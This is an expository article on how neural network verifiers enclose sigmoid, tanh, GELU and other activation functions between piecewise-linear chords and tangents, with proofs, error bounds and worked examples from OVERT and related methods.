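# Piecewise-Linear Upper and Lower Bounds for Activation Functions in Neural Network Verification

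## What problem do bounds on activation functions solve?

Neural network verification is the branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically, rather than check by testing, that a neural network behaves acceptably for every input in some region. Piecewise-linear bounds on activation functions are one of its basic tools. Each neuron applies a one-dimensional nonlinear function, called an activation function, to its weighted input. Many common activation functions are smooth curves, but the solvers that carry out the proofs work best with straight lines. A verifier therefore replaces each curve with straight pieces above and below it, and works with the strip between them.

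Verification aims to prove narrower properties than overall correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat correctly. But we can define weaker requirements, such as that a small change in brightness should not turn "cat" into "dog", or that a collision-avoidance network should turn an aircraft right when an intruder approaches from the left. Such a requirement covers infinitely many inputs, so testing cannot check them all.

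### Networks, ranges and the verification question

A feedforward network is a chain of layers. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines a layer by a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f. The layer takes a vector x, forms the weighted sums z = Ax + b, and outputs f(z), where f usually acts on each component of z separately. The next layer takes that output as its input. Everything except f is ordinary linear algebra. Four activation functions matter most here:

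- ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises with slope 1;
- the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shape;
- tanh(z) = (e^z − e^(−z))/(e^z + e^(−z)), a similar S-shape from −1 to 1;
- GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The weighted sum that enters a neuron varies with the network's input. The neuron's pre-activation range is an interval [l, u] that provably contains this sum for all the inputs under consideration, though it need not be the smallest such interval. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* that a finite range always exists when the inputs are bounded and the activation functions are continuous, because continuous functions map closed, bounded sets to closed, bounded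 sets. A bound on the activation function has to hold only inside this range, so if a neuron's weighted sum stays between 0 and 1, the bound need not hold at −5.

The method that finds these ranges with the least computation is interval bound propagation, which works through the network layer by layer. A weighted sum is smallest when each positive weight multiplies the lowest value of its input and each negative weight multiplies the highest. Swapping these choices gives the largest value. For an increasing activation function, the values at the two ends of the range bound the output. In one of Albarghouthi's examples, a neuron computes 2x₁ + x₂ and applies ReLU, with x₁ in [0, 1] and x₂ in [2, 3]. Its pre-activation and output ranges are both [2, 5].

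Interval arithmetic is simple, but it ignores how neurons depend on one another. Another of Albarghouthi's networks adds x to −x. The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the method adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and returns [−1, 1]. GELU needs extra care for a different reason, because it falls below zero before it rises. On [−1, 0], its endpoint values are about −0.159 and 0, but GELU(−0.75) is about −0.170, so using only the endpoint values would give a false lower bound.

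The verification question is whether the network's output satisfies a required property for every input x in a given box, which is defined by a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of x. In the cat example, the box contains every image whose pixels differ from the original by at most 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the property is that the score for "cat" stays above the score for "dog".

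### What an over-approximation proves

The reachable set is the set of all outputs that the network can produce from inputs in the box. For a system that changes over time, such as a pendulum that a network controls, it is the set of states the system can reach from its starting states. The property fails exactly when the reachable set overlaps an unsafe set, such as all outputs where "dog" scores higher than "cat".

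When a network has two outputs, each output pair is a point in the plane. The reachable set is an irregular region in that plane, and the unsafe set is another region. The verifier cannot compute the reachable set exactly, but it can compute a polygon that is guaranteed to contain it. This polygon is called an over-approximation because it may also include points that no input produces. If the polygon does not intersect the unsafe set, the network is safe. If they do intersect, the verifier cannot tell whether the network is safe, because the intersection may contain reachable outputs or only points that no input produces.

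*OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021), an algorithm for proving the safety of systems that neural networks control, relies on this asymmetry. A proof that the over-approximation contains no violation also holds for the original system, but a violation in the over-approximation may be spurious, meaning that the original system does not show it. A user can often check by running the real network on the suspect input. If the output is safe, that alarm was false, but other inputs may still violate the property, so the verifier needs a tighter polygon.

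A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it proves every true property. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai et al., 2022), a survey of 39 verification methods, describes soundness as ruling out missed violations and completeness as ruling out false alarms. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar et al., 2023) uses the terms differently, calling an algorithm sound if all its answers, positive or negative, are correct, and complete if it always terminates.

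Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a verifier that returns "not proved" for every property is sound. Over-approximation gives up completeness for speed, so it can fail to prove properties that are true. How many it misses depends on how closely the over-approximated region fits the set of outputs the network can actually produce.

### Why ReLU suits linear solvers and smooth curves do not

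Linear arithmetic can describe ReLU exactly, because the function consists of two straight pieces, with output 0 when z ≤ 0 and output z when z > 0. *Reluplex* (2017), an early solver for neural network verification, added ReLU constraints to a solver for linear arithmetic. *Reluplex* reports results on networks from a prototype of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, which were ten times larger than the networks earlier methods could analyse.

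Once each ReLU is fixed to one of its two pieces, the remaining problem is a linear program, which has linear constraints over real numbers and can be solved in polynomial time. The difficulty is the number of combinations of pieces, which can be as high as 2^n for a network with n ReLUs. The four-ReLU example network that Meng and colleagues use gives 16 cases.

Deciding whether some allowed input leads to a specified kind of output is NP-complete for ReLU networks. A computer can quickly check a proposed "yes" answer, but a method that quickly decides every case would also give fast methods for all other problems with that feature. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found gaps in the original proof and repaired them. The original proof relied on guessing an input that produces the specified output and running the network on it, but didn't show that such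 an input could be short enough to write down. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron is on and solve the resulting linear program.

The argument covers every piecewise-linear activation function, however many pieces it has. It also shows that the difficulty comes from choosing among the pieces, because the problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of piecewise-linear neurons has a fixed limit. Without that limit, the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output.

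Linear arithmetic cannot define sigmoid, tanh or GELU exactly. A formula in linear arithmetic combines finitely many linear inequalities, so any one-dimensional function it defines has a graph made of finitely many straight pieces. The graphs of these three functions are curved. Sigmoid and tanh are defined using the exponential function, and GELU using an integral of an exponential.

It is not clear whether an algorithm for the exact question exists. Isac and colleagues proved that the question is decidable, meaning that such an algorithm exists, for networks with a set of activation functions including the sigmoid and tanh if and only if the first-order theory of the real numbers with addition, multiplication and the exponential is decidable. Alfred Tarski asked in the 1950s whether that theory is decidable. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that it is if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement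 in number theory, is true. According to Bollig, the matter was still open for sigmoid and tanh networks in April 2026. *Verisig* (2018) proves that the question is decidable in the easier special case of sigmoid networks with one hidden layer, under mild assumptions on the weights.

Isac and colleagues report that finding a network's extreme outputs to within a chosen error is NP-complete for activation functions with limited slope, such as the sigmoid. This puts the approximate problem for smooth networks in the same class as the exact problem for ReLU networks, which is a good reason to approximate. For a safety proof, however, the direction of the error must be known. Enclosing tanh between two piecewise-linear curves ensures that the approximation cannot hide a violation, as a single curve that only runs close to tanh could.

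### From constant boxes to sloping lines

Pulina and Tacchella published the earliest remedy, which used flat pieces, in 2010. As Schwartz and colleagues describe it, the method cuts the domain of the activation function into subintervals of equal width p. Because the sigmoid and tanh always increase, their values at the two ends of a subinterval bound every value in between, so the curve stays inside a series of boxes. If the proof fails, the method lowers p and tries again with narrower boxes.

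Albarghouthi works through the sigmoid with cuts at −1, 0 and 1. The book prints the values at −1 and 1 as 0.26 and 0.73 wherever they occur. Since σ(−1) is about 0.2689 and σ(1) about 0.7311, those figures are safe as lower limits but slightly too small as upper limits. Rounding each limit away from the curve gives sound boxes:

| Weighted input z | Lower limit on σ(z) | Upper limit on σ(z) |
|---|---|---|
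| z ≤ −1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −1 < z ≤ 0 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 0 < z ≤ 1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |
| z > 1 | 0.73 | 1 |

The same method works for any increasing or decreasing function, and more cuts give a closer fit. But each box adds a case for the solver to handle, and the problem is hard because the solver must choose among cases.

Sloping lines buy far more accuracy per piece. Take z between 0 and 1, where the box leaves a gap of about 0.23 between its floor and its ceiling. The sigmoid curves downward on this stretch, so the straight line through its end points runs below it and the tangent at 0.5 runs above it. With safe rounding the two lines are

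0.5 + 0.231z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.505 + 0.235z.

The gap between the upper and lower bounds is at most 0.009. A verifier using flat boxes would have to split the same interval into 26 boxes to get a gap that small.

Sloping lines also capture how the output changes with the input, which matters more as networks get deeper. Consider a tiny network that computes y = σ(x) − 0.2x for x in [0, 1], and call it unsafe when y reaches 0.6. The box bounds σ(x) between 0.5 and 0.74, and 0.2x lies between 0 and 0.2, so y could be anything from 0.3 to 0.74 and the proof fails. With the sloping lines, the terms in x largely cancel, leaving 0.5 + 0.031x ≤ y ≤ 0.505 + 0.035x. So y stays between 0.5 and 0.54, and the network is safe. The true range is about 0.5 to 0.531.

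Sloped bounds do not improve on constant bounds in every respect. For ReLU on [−1, 1], Albarghouthi compares the box, of area 2, with a parallelogram of area 1 between the lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The parallelogram allows outputs down to −0.5, although ReLU never produces a negative number. Each shape excludes points that the other allows, so area is only a rough guide to which one will suffice for a given proof.

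### Two meanings of "envelope"

Writers use the word "envelope" in two senses. In the looser sense, a piecewise-linear envelope is any pair of functions made of straight pieces, one never above the activation function and one never below it on a stated interval. The bounds do not need to be tight. For a function e on [a, b], Sidrane and colleagues compute such a pair, e_LB and e_UB, with e_LB(x) ≤ e(x) ≤ e_UB(x) for every x in the interval.

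The word "envelope" has a stricter meaning in convex analysis, where the concave envelope is the smallest concave function above the curve and the convex envelope is the largest convex function below it. "Convex hull bounds" is a less ambiguous name for this pair. They are the tightest concave upper bound and the tightest convex lower bound, but bounds without these shape restrictions can be tighter.

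On [−1, 1], ReLU is its own convex envelope, but its concave envelope is the line 0.5z + 0.5, which lies 0.5 above ReLU at z = 0. A piecewise-linear envelope in the looser sense can follow ReLU exactly from above and below, leaving no gap. Convex hull bounds also need not be piecewise linear. The sigmoid, for example, is concave on [0, 1], so it is its own concave envelope there. Although convex hull bounds can leave a wider gap, they enclose a convex region, which a solver can handle without splitting into cases. If the upper bound follows the bend in ReLU, the region is no longer convex and the solver has two cases to handle.

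## Why does a chord bound a curve on one side and a tangent on the other?

One of the two sloping lines that enclosed the sigmoid on [0, 1] was a chord, the straight line through two points of a curve. The other was a tangent, which touches the curve at one point and has the curve's slope there. Which of them lies on top depends only on which way the curve bends. A function is convex where it curves upward, like z², and concave where it curves downward, like the sigmoid to the right of zero. If the function bends only one way over the pre-activation range [l, u], the rule is:

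| | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | chord from l to u | tangent at any point of the range |
| Concave | tangent at any point of the range | chord from l to u |

Current verifiers use this rule. On ranges below zero, where tanh is convex, *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the chord as the upper line and the tangent at the midpoint as the lower line. *Certified but Private* (2026), which combines neural network guarantees with zero-knowledge proofs, uses the midpoint tangent as the upper line on a concave range. For the lower line, it applies the same procedure to the reflected function −σ(−z) over [−u, −l]. The reflected function is convex there, so the procedure returns a chord, which is then reflected back.

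### The proof for chords

The definition of convexity already contains the chord bound. According to Cheung (2010), in *Convex functions*, a function f is convex if, for any two points x and y of its domain and any weight λ between 0 and 1,

f(λx + (1 − λ)y) ≤ λf(x) + (1 − λ)f(y).

With x = u and y = l, the left side is the height of the curve at the point a fraction λ of the way from l to u, and the right side is the height of the chord at that point. As λ runs from 0 to 1, this covers every point between l and u, so the curve never rises above the chord on that range. Sidrane and colleagues derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, which is the same as the definition for two points and extends it to weighted averages of any number of points.

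The bound holds only between the two points that the chord joins. The chord of z² from 0 to 1 is the line z, but at z = 2 the line has height 2 and the curve has height 4. A verifier that underestimates the pre-activation range can therefore produce a false bound even if it computes the chord correctly.

### The proof for tangents

For tangents, the claim is that a convex function satisfies

f(z) ≥ f(c) + f′(c)(z − c)

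for all z and c in the range. The right side is the height at z of the tangent drawn at c. Cheung's proof starts at c and moves a fraction λ of the way towards z. By convexity, f(c + λ(z − c)) is at most f(c) + λ[f(z) − f(c)]. Subtracting f(c) and dividing by λ gives

[f(c + λ(z − c)) − f(c)] / λ ≤ f(z) − f(c).

As λ shrinks to zero, the left side approaches f′(c)(z − c), which gives the inequality.

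The argument works for every c, so a verifier can choose any tangent point. A poor choice makes the bound looser but never false. This helps because software often finds good tangent points with a numerical solver, which gives only an approximate answer.

A function f is concave exactly when −f is convex. Multiplying both inequalities by −1 reverses them, which gives the second row of the table.

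### Checking the sign of the second derivative

If f″ ≥ 0 throughout the range, the slope f′ never decreases, and both bounds follow from that, so there is no need to test the definition of convexity on every pair of points.

By the mean value theorem, f(z) − f(c) = f′(ξ)(z − c) for some point ξ between c and z. If z lies to the right of c, so does ξ, and f′(ξ) ≥ f′(c). If z lies to the left, then f′(ξ) ≤ f′(c), but z − c is negative. In both cases f(z) − f(c) is at least f′(c)(z − c), which is the tangent bound.

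The chord bound follows from the tangent bound. The tangent at any point z in the range lies on or below both end points of the curve, so it also lies on or below the chord joining them. Since the tangent meets the curve at z, the chord is at or above the curve there.

For the sigmoid, σ″ = σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ). The first two factors are always positive, and the third is negative when σ > 1/2, that is, when z > 0. The sigmoid is therefore convex below zero and concave above it, so the chord-and-tangent rule does not apply directly to a range that contains zero in its interior. For example, the chord from −2 to 2 is above the curve at −1 and below it at 1. A verifier has to split such a range or choose its lines differently.

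### Kinks

ReLU has no derivative at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The chord proof doesn't use derivatives, so it applies to ReLU unchanged, and the tangent proof needs only a small change.

Portland State University's *Introduction to Mathematical Analysis I* proves that a convex function on the real line has a left derivative and a right derivative at every point c. The left derivative is the least upper bound of the slopes of chords from c to points on its left. The right derivative is the greatest lower bound of the slopes of chords from c to points on its right, and it is at least as large as the left derivative. Consider a line through (c, f(c)) whose slope m is anywhere from the left derivative to the right derivative. Every chord from c to a point on its right has slope at least m, so the curve stays on or above the line there. Every chord from c to a point on its left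 has slope at most m, and a smaller slope leads to a higher point when moving left, so the curve stays on or above the line on that side too.

The allowed slopes at the kink of |z| run from −1 to 1. For ReLU they run from 0 to 1, so every line mz with 0 ≤ m ≤ 1 is a valid lower bound. The line 0.5z, the lower side of Albarghouthi's parallelogram, is one such bound.

Checking only the second derivative can give the wrong answer about convexity when a function has kinks. The second derivative of −|z| is zero everywhere except at z = 0, where it doesn't exist, but the function is concave and not convex because its slope drops from 1 to −1 at the kink. A convex function's slope never falls, even at a kink. Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks*, avoid the problem by cutting the range at every kink. They then draw tangents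 at both ends of each piece, using the right derivative at the left end and the left derivative at the right end.

### How far the lines can be from the curve

Let h = u − l be the width of the range, and let M be an upper bound on |f″| over that range. Then the chord and the midpoint tangent both stay within Mh²/8 of the curve.

The University of Bath's *Interpolation*, a set of lecture notes, proves the chord half by finding an exact expression for the error. Write e(t) for the curve minus the chord at t, and w(t) for (t − l)(t − u). Fix a point z strictly inside the range and consider

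g(t) = e(t) − [e(z)/w(z)]·w(t).

This function is zero at l, at z and at u. Between two zeros of a smooth function its slope must vanish somewhere (Rolle's theorem), so g′ has at least two zeros and g″ has at least one, at some point ξ. The chord is straight and adds nothing to the second derivative, so g″(t) = f″(t) − 2e(z)/w(z). Setting this to zero at ξ gives

e(z) = ½ f″(ξ)(z − l)(z − u).

The product (z − l)(z − u) is negative inside the range, and its size is greatest at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. Hence |e(z)| ≤ Mh²/8. When f″ ≥ 0, the formula also gives e(z) ≤ 0, so the chord lies on or above the curve, which confirms the rule in the table.

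For the tangent, Taylor's formula with the Lagrange remainder, which Leipzig University's *Local Extrema of Function* states and proves, gives

f(z) = f(c) + f′(c)(z − c) + ½ f″(ξ)(z − c)²

for some ξ between c and z. The last term is the gap between curve and tangent, and it is at most M(z − c)²/2 in size. With c at the midpoint, z is never more than h/2 away, and the limit is again Mh²/8. With c at an end of the range, z can be a full h away, so the limit is Mh²/2, four times as large.

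The two errors do not peak in the same place. The chord meets the curve at both ends and is loosest somewhere inside, while the midpoint tangent meets it in the middle and is loosest at an end. Adding the two error limits at a point z, with m for the midpoint, gives

½M[(z − l)(u − z) + (z − m)²] = Mh²/8,

because (z − l)(u − z) equals h²/4 − (z − m)². So the whole strip between the chord and the midpoint tangent is never wider than Mh²/8, the same limit that holds for each line alone. No smaller constant would work for every function. For the parabola Mz²/2 the chord and the midpoint tangent are parallel, and the vertical distance between them is exactly Mh²/8.

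### The sigmoid on [0, 2]

The sigmoid is concave on [0, 2], so the chord is the lower bound and a tangent is the upper bound. The chord joins (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881) and has slope 0.1904. The tangent at the midpoint, z = 1, passes through (1, 0.7311) with slope 0.1966. Rounding each line away from the curve gives

0.5 + 0.190z ≤ σ(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z.

M is easiest to find from tanh. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) writes the second derivative of tanh as −2α(1 − α)(1 + α), where α = tanh(z). Its absolute value peaks at about 0.7698, when α = ±1/√3. Since σ(z) = (1 + tanh(z/2))/2, differentiating twice divides this maximum by 8, so M ≈ 0.0962 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's second derivative reaches this size at z ≈ 1.32, which lies inside the range. With h = 2, the limit Mh²/8 is 0.0481.

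The actual gaps come close to that. The chord is furthest from the curve at z ≈ 1.07, where they have the same slope, and the gap there is 0.0409. The tangent is furthest from the curve at z = 2, where its height is 0.9277 and the curve's is 0.8808, a gap of 0.0469. At the other end, the tangent's gap is only 0.0344.

Now cut the range at 1 and draw a chord and a midpoint tangent on each half:

| Range | Largest gap, chord | Largest gap, midpoint tangent | Limit with M = 0.0962 |
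|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | 0.0409 | 0.0469 | 0.0481 |
| [0, 1] | 0.0071 | 0.0089 | 0.0120 |
| [1, 2] | 0.0116 | 0.0119 | 0.0120 |

Halving the width divides the limit by four, because h appears squared, but the actual gaps need not shrink by exactly that factor. Here the worst chord gap falls by a factor of 3.5 and the worst tangent gap by 3.9. The gaps are smaller on [0, 1] than on [1, 2] because the sigmoid is almost straight near zero, and a single M for the whole range does not reflect this. The difference is even greater far from zero. On [4, 6], |σ″| stays below 0.0171, so the limit for this range of width 2 is below 0.009.

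Halving the width of the pieces divides the error by a factor that approaches four as the pieces get narrower. The University of Bath notes show this for the convex function exp(z²), using chords over equal pieces of [0, 1]. The error, measured at the midpoints of the pieces, falls from 0.0260 with 8 pieces to 0.00719 with 16, 0.00189 with 32 and 0.000485 with 64. The successive ratios are 3.62, 3.80 and 3.90.

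As pieces get narrower, the gap shrinks much more slowly with flat pieces than with sloping ones. Patera and Yano (2014), in *Interpolation*, show that a constant piece of width h has an error of at most h times the largest slope, so halving the width halves that limit. Making the gap 100 times smaller takes roughly 100 times as many flat pieces, but only about 10 times as many sloping ones.

### Why the midpoint is a good place for the tangent

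Any tangent to a concave curve is a valid upper bound, but some are much looser than others. Sidrane and colleagues call an upper bound tightest when the area between it and the curve is smallest, and they prove that the tightest tangent to a strictly concave function over [l, u] is the one at the midpoint. This holds because the area under a straight line over [l, u] is the width of the interval times the line's height at the midpoint. An upper bound can't be lower than the curve at that point, and the midpoint tangent touches the curve there, so it has the smallest possible area.

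This argument covers every straight upper bound, whether or not it is a tangent. It also shows that the best bound is unique when the curve has a derivative at the midpoint, because any other line through that point would cross the curve. For a convex function, the same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the midpoint tangent is the best straight lower bound.

On [0, 2], the area between the sigmoid and its tangent is 0.028 for the tangent at the midpoint, 0.066 for the tangent at 0, and 0.118 for the tangent at 2.

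It is also reasonable to minimize the worst-case gap instead of the area, and the tangent parallel to the chord does this. For the sigmoid on [0, 2], this tangent touches the curve at z ≈ 1.07, and its gap is 0.0409 at both ends, compared with a worst-case gap of 0.0469 for the midpoint tangent. The area rises only from 0.0283 to 0.0288. No straight upper bound has a smaller worst-case gap, because the curve is 0.0409 above the chord at z ≈ 1.07, and a line less than 0.0409 above the chord at both ends would pass below the curve there.

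Finding the tangent parallel to the chord requires solving for the point where the curve has the chord's slope, whereas finding the midpoint takes one addition and one division. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* uses midpoint tangents to bound tanh, and a line parallel to the chord to bound the derivative of tanh on a range where that derivative is convex.

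## How is an activation function split into convex and concave segments and bounded piece by piece?

The chord-and-tangent rule does not cover a range with both kinds of curvature, such as [−2, 2] for the sigmoid. Sidrane and colleagues give the example of tanh on [−π/2, π/2]. The curve runs from (−1.571, −0.917) to (1.571, 0.917), so its chord is the line 0.584z. The chord crosses the curve at 0, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound over the whole range. As an upper bound, it would be too low by up to 0.197, at z ≈ 0.767.

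The midpoint tangent also fails, because it is the line z, which lies above tanh to the right of 0 and below it to the left. Straight lines that do stay above the whole curve are much looser than a bound made of several pieces. The solution is to split the range at 0, where tanh changes from convex to concave, and apply the rule to each half.

### Where common activation functions change curvature

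An inflection point is a point where a function changes between convex and concave. The second derivative of a smooth function changes sign there, so a verifier locates the cuts by finding those sign changes. In the table, σ is the sigmoid and φ is the density of the standard normal distribution.

| Function | Second derivative | Convex | Concave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ) | z ≤ 0 | z ≥ 0 |
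| tanh | −2 tanh(z)(1 − tanh²(z)) | z ≤ 0 | z ≥ 0 |
| arctan | −2z/(1 + z²)² | z ≤ 0 | z ≥ 0 |
| Softplus, ln(1 + e^z) | σ(1 − σ) | everywhere | nowhere |
| Standard ELU: z for z ≥ 0, e^z − 1 for z < 0 | e^z for z < 0, 0 for z > 0 | everywhere | only where it is straight, z ≥ 0 |
| GELU, zΦ(z) | φ(z)(2 − z²) | −√2 to √2 (±1.414) | outside that interval |
| SiLU or Swish, zσ(z) | σ(1 − σ)(2 − z·tanh(z/2)) | about −2.40 to 2.40 | outside that interval |
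| Sine | −sin(z) | π to 2π, repeating every 2π | 0 to π, repeating every 2π |

*Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) works out the sign of the second derivative for the sigmoid, tanh, softplus, ELU and Swish. GELU is zΦ(z), so its slope is Φ(z) + zφ(z) by the product rule. Since φ′(z) = −zφ(z), differentiating again gives 2φ(z) − z²φ(z), which is zero only at ±√2. In *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026), Kern, Manino and colleagues use these two points to decide where a chord or a tangent bounds GELU.

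The inflection points of SiLU have no such simple formula. They are the solutions of z·tanh(z/2) = 2. The left side is the same for z and −z and increases for positive z, so there is one solution on each side of zero. The left side is 1.9996 at z = 2.399 and 2.0008 at z = 2.400, so the positive solution lies between those values. Some networks use the more general form zσ(βz) with β > 0, whose inflection points are at about ±2.40/β.

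A verifier needs different split points for GELU and SiLU, even though their plots look similar. Between z = 1.414 and z = 2.399, GELU is concave but SiLU is still convex, so a tangent to SiLU is not a valid upper bound there. For example, the tangent at z = 2 has height 1.216 at z = 1.5, which is below SiLU's value of 1.226.

ELU also has a version that multiplies e^z − 1 by a constant α. Its slope approaches α as z rises to 0 and is 1 for positive z. If α is positive and at most 1, the slope never decreases, so the function is convex. If α is greater than 1, the slope drops at 0 and the verifier has to split the function there. With α = 2, the chord from z = −1 to z = 1 has height −0.132 at z = 0, below the function's value of 0, so it is not an upper bound.

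The table includes sine because Sidrane and colleagues bound the equations of motion of physical systems as well as neural networks, and a pendulum's equation contains a sine. *Global Optimization Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Programs with Trigonometric Functions* (2025) likewise starts from cuts at 0, π and 2π. The derivative of tanh, which *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* also bounds, is concave between its inflection points at ±arctanh(1/√3) (about ±0.658) and convex outside them.

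Only inflection points inside the pre-activation range require a cut, so GELU needs none on [−1, 1] and two on [−3, 3]. On the wider range, the upper bound consists of tangents in the two outer regions and chords in the middle one. A single chord across the middle region has slope 0.5 and lies 0.596 above the curve at z = 0. Adding a cut at 0, with a chord on each side, reduces the largest gap in that region to 0.117.

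The OVERT software stores the convex and concave intervals of sine, cosine, exponentials, logarithms, tanh, powers and reciprocals. For other functions, Sidrane and colleagues suggest either computing the second derivative symbolically and finding its zeros with a root finder that returns intervals guaranteed to contain them, or checking the finished bounds independently. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) instead starts by fitting a piecewise-linear approximation without using the curvature, then extends it to an upper and a lower envelope.

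### OVERT's construction

OVERT builds the upper and the lower bound separately, region by region:

1. It cuts the range at every inflection point inside it. On each resulting region [a, b], the function is either convex or concave.
2. Where the rule calls for chords, OVERT chooses points a = x₀ < x₁ < … < xₙ = b and joins neighbouring points of the curve with straight lines.
3. Where the rule calls for tangents, OVERT divides the region into n pieces, with n at least 2. The first piece follows the tangent at a, the last follows the tangent at b, and each piece in between follows the tangent at its own midpoint. Neighbouring tangents meet at the breakpoints.
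4. A numerical solver places the breakpoints so as to make the area between bound and curve small.

The tangents at a and b make the bounds of adjacent regions join. A chord meets the curve at both ends of its region, but a midpoint tangent does not. If OVERT bounded tanh on [0, π/2] from above with only a midpoint tangent, the chord on the left half would end at height 0 and the tangent on the right half would start at height 0.208. With tangents at the ends of the region, the upper bound meets the curve there and passes through (0, 0) without a jump.

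OVERT writes the whole bound as one formula with a single height yᵢ at each breakpoint xᵢ, so the bound must be continuous. The formula is the sum of the products yᵢβᵢ(z), where βᵢ is a tent-shaped function that equals 1 at xᵢ, falls in a straight line to 0 at the neighbouring breakpoints and stays at 0 beyond them. Between two neighbouring breakpoints, only their two tents are above zero, and their weighted sum is the straight line joining the two heights. The tents consist of maxima and minima of straight lines, which solvers for ReLU networks can handle.

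Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use the same one-dimensional construction in OvertPoly, a later verifier for systems steered by neural networks.

### The construction of Kofnov and colleagues

Kofnov and colleagues take a range from interval bound propagation and split it at the activation function's kinks and inflection points. They then divide each region into subintervals, with the user choosing either the division points or the number of subintervals. Where the function is straight, it serves as its own upper and lower bound.

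On each subinterval [p, q], the chord bound consists of one chord from p to the midpoint m = (p + q)/2 and another from m to q. The algorithm splits at the midpoint without searching for a better position.

The tangent bound also has two pieces. It follows the tangent at p until that line crosses the tangent at q, and then follows the tangent at q. Setting the heights of the two tangents equal at a point c gives

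f(p) + f′(p)(c − p) = f(q) + f′(q)(c − q),

and solving for c gives

c = [f(p) − f(q) − p·f′(p) + q·f′(q)] / [f′(q) − f′(p)].

The tangents at p and q always cross between those points. On a concave subinterval, each tangent meets the curve at its own endpoint and is on or above it at the other, so the order of the two tangents switches somewhere in between. The denominator is zero only if the slopes at p and q are equal, which on a convex or concave subinterval means that the function is straight there and needs no tangents.

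OVERT uses the same formula, written in a different order, to find where neighbouring tangents meet. The two algorithms differ mainly in where they draw the tangents and how they place the chord breakpoints. With one subinterval per region, Kofnov and colleagues get the same tangent bound as OVERT does with two pieces.

The tangents at p and q and the chord between them form a triangle that contains the curve. *Sequence of Polyhedral Relaxations for Nonlinear Univariate Functions* (2020) uses such triangles directly in optimisation. *Building Formulations for Piecewise Linear Relaxations of Nonlinear Functions* (2023) adds a tangent at an interior point, which cuts off the triangle's tip. Kofnov and colleagues replace the chord with two chords, which fit the curve more closely but make the region non-convex.

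If an activation function never decreases, its bounds never decrease either, because chords and tangents of a rising curve do not slope downwards. The bounds also meet the curve at both ends of the range, so they have the same smallest and largest values as the function. The proof for whole networks relies on these properties and covers only activation functions that never decrease. It does not cover GELU, which falls before it rises, although the chords and tangents still bound GELU on its own.

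Kofnov and colleagues also state that using more segments reduces the error at every point. This is true if the new cuts include all the old ones, as they do when the user halves every subinterval. Otherwise the bound can get worse at some points even as its largest gap from the function shrinks. For z² on [0, 1], moving from two equal subintervals to three raises the upper bound at z = 0.25 from 0.0625 to 0.0694.

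### The tanh example in full

Sidrane and colleagues bound tanh on [−π/2, π/2] with two pieces per region on each side. The left half is convex, so its upper bound consists of chords. The right half is concave, so its upper bound consists of tangents. The complete upper bound joins five points:

| Point | How it arises |
|---|---|
| (−1.571, −0.917) | left end of the range, on the curve |
| (−0.767, −0.645) | breakpoint between the two chords, on the curve |
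| (0, 0) | inflection point, on the curve |
| (0.794, 0.794) | crossing of the tangents at 0 and π/2 |
| (1.571, 0.917) | right end of the range, on the curve |

The first, third and last points follow from tanh(0) = 0 and tanh(π/2) = 0.9172. The second is on the curve because tanh(−0.767) = −0.645. It also satisfies OVERT's condition for a small area, that the curve's slope at a breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining the breakpoints on either side. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(z), which is 1 − 0.645² = 0.584 at this point. The line from (−1.571, −0.917) to (0, 0) has slope 0.917/1.571, which is also 0.584.

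For the fourth point, the tangent at 0 is the line z. The tangent at π/2 has slope 1 − 0.9172² = 0.1588, so its height is 0.9172 + 0.1588(z − 1.5708). The two lines meet where

z = (0.9172 − 0.1588 × 1.5708)/(1 − 0.1588) = 0.794,

and because the first line is z, the height there is also 0.794.

Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), rotating the upper bound 180° about the origin gives the lower bound. It joins the points (−1.571, −0.917), (−0.794, −0.794), (0, 0), (0.767, 0.645) and (1.571, 0.917). The lower bound uses tangents on the left half, where the upper bound uses chords, and chords on the right half.

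The upper bound fits the curve unevenly:

| Piece of the upper bound | Type | Slope | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.571 to −0.767 | chord | 0.338 | 0.043, at z ≈ −1.14 |
| −0.767 to 0 | chord | 0.841 | 0.044, at z ≈ −0.42 |
| 0 to 0.794 | tangent at 0 | 1 | 0.133, at z ≈ 0.794 |
| 0.794 to 1.571 | tangent at π/2 | 0.159 | 0.133, at z ≈ 0.794 |

The gap where the two tangents cross is three times as large as the gap on either chord. Each tangent touches the curve at the far end of its piece, so the bound is furthest from the curve where the tangents cross.

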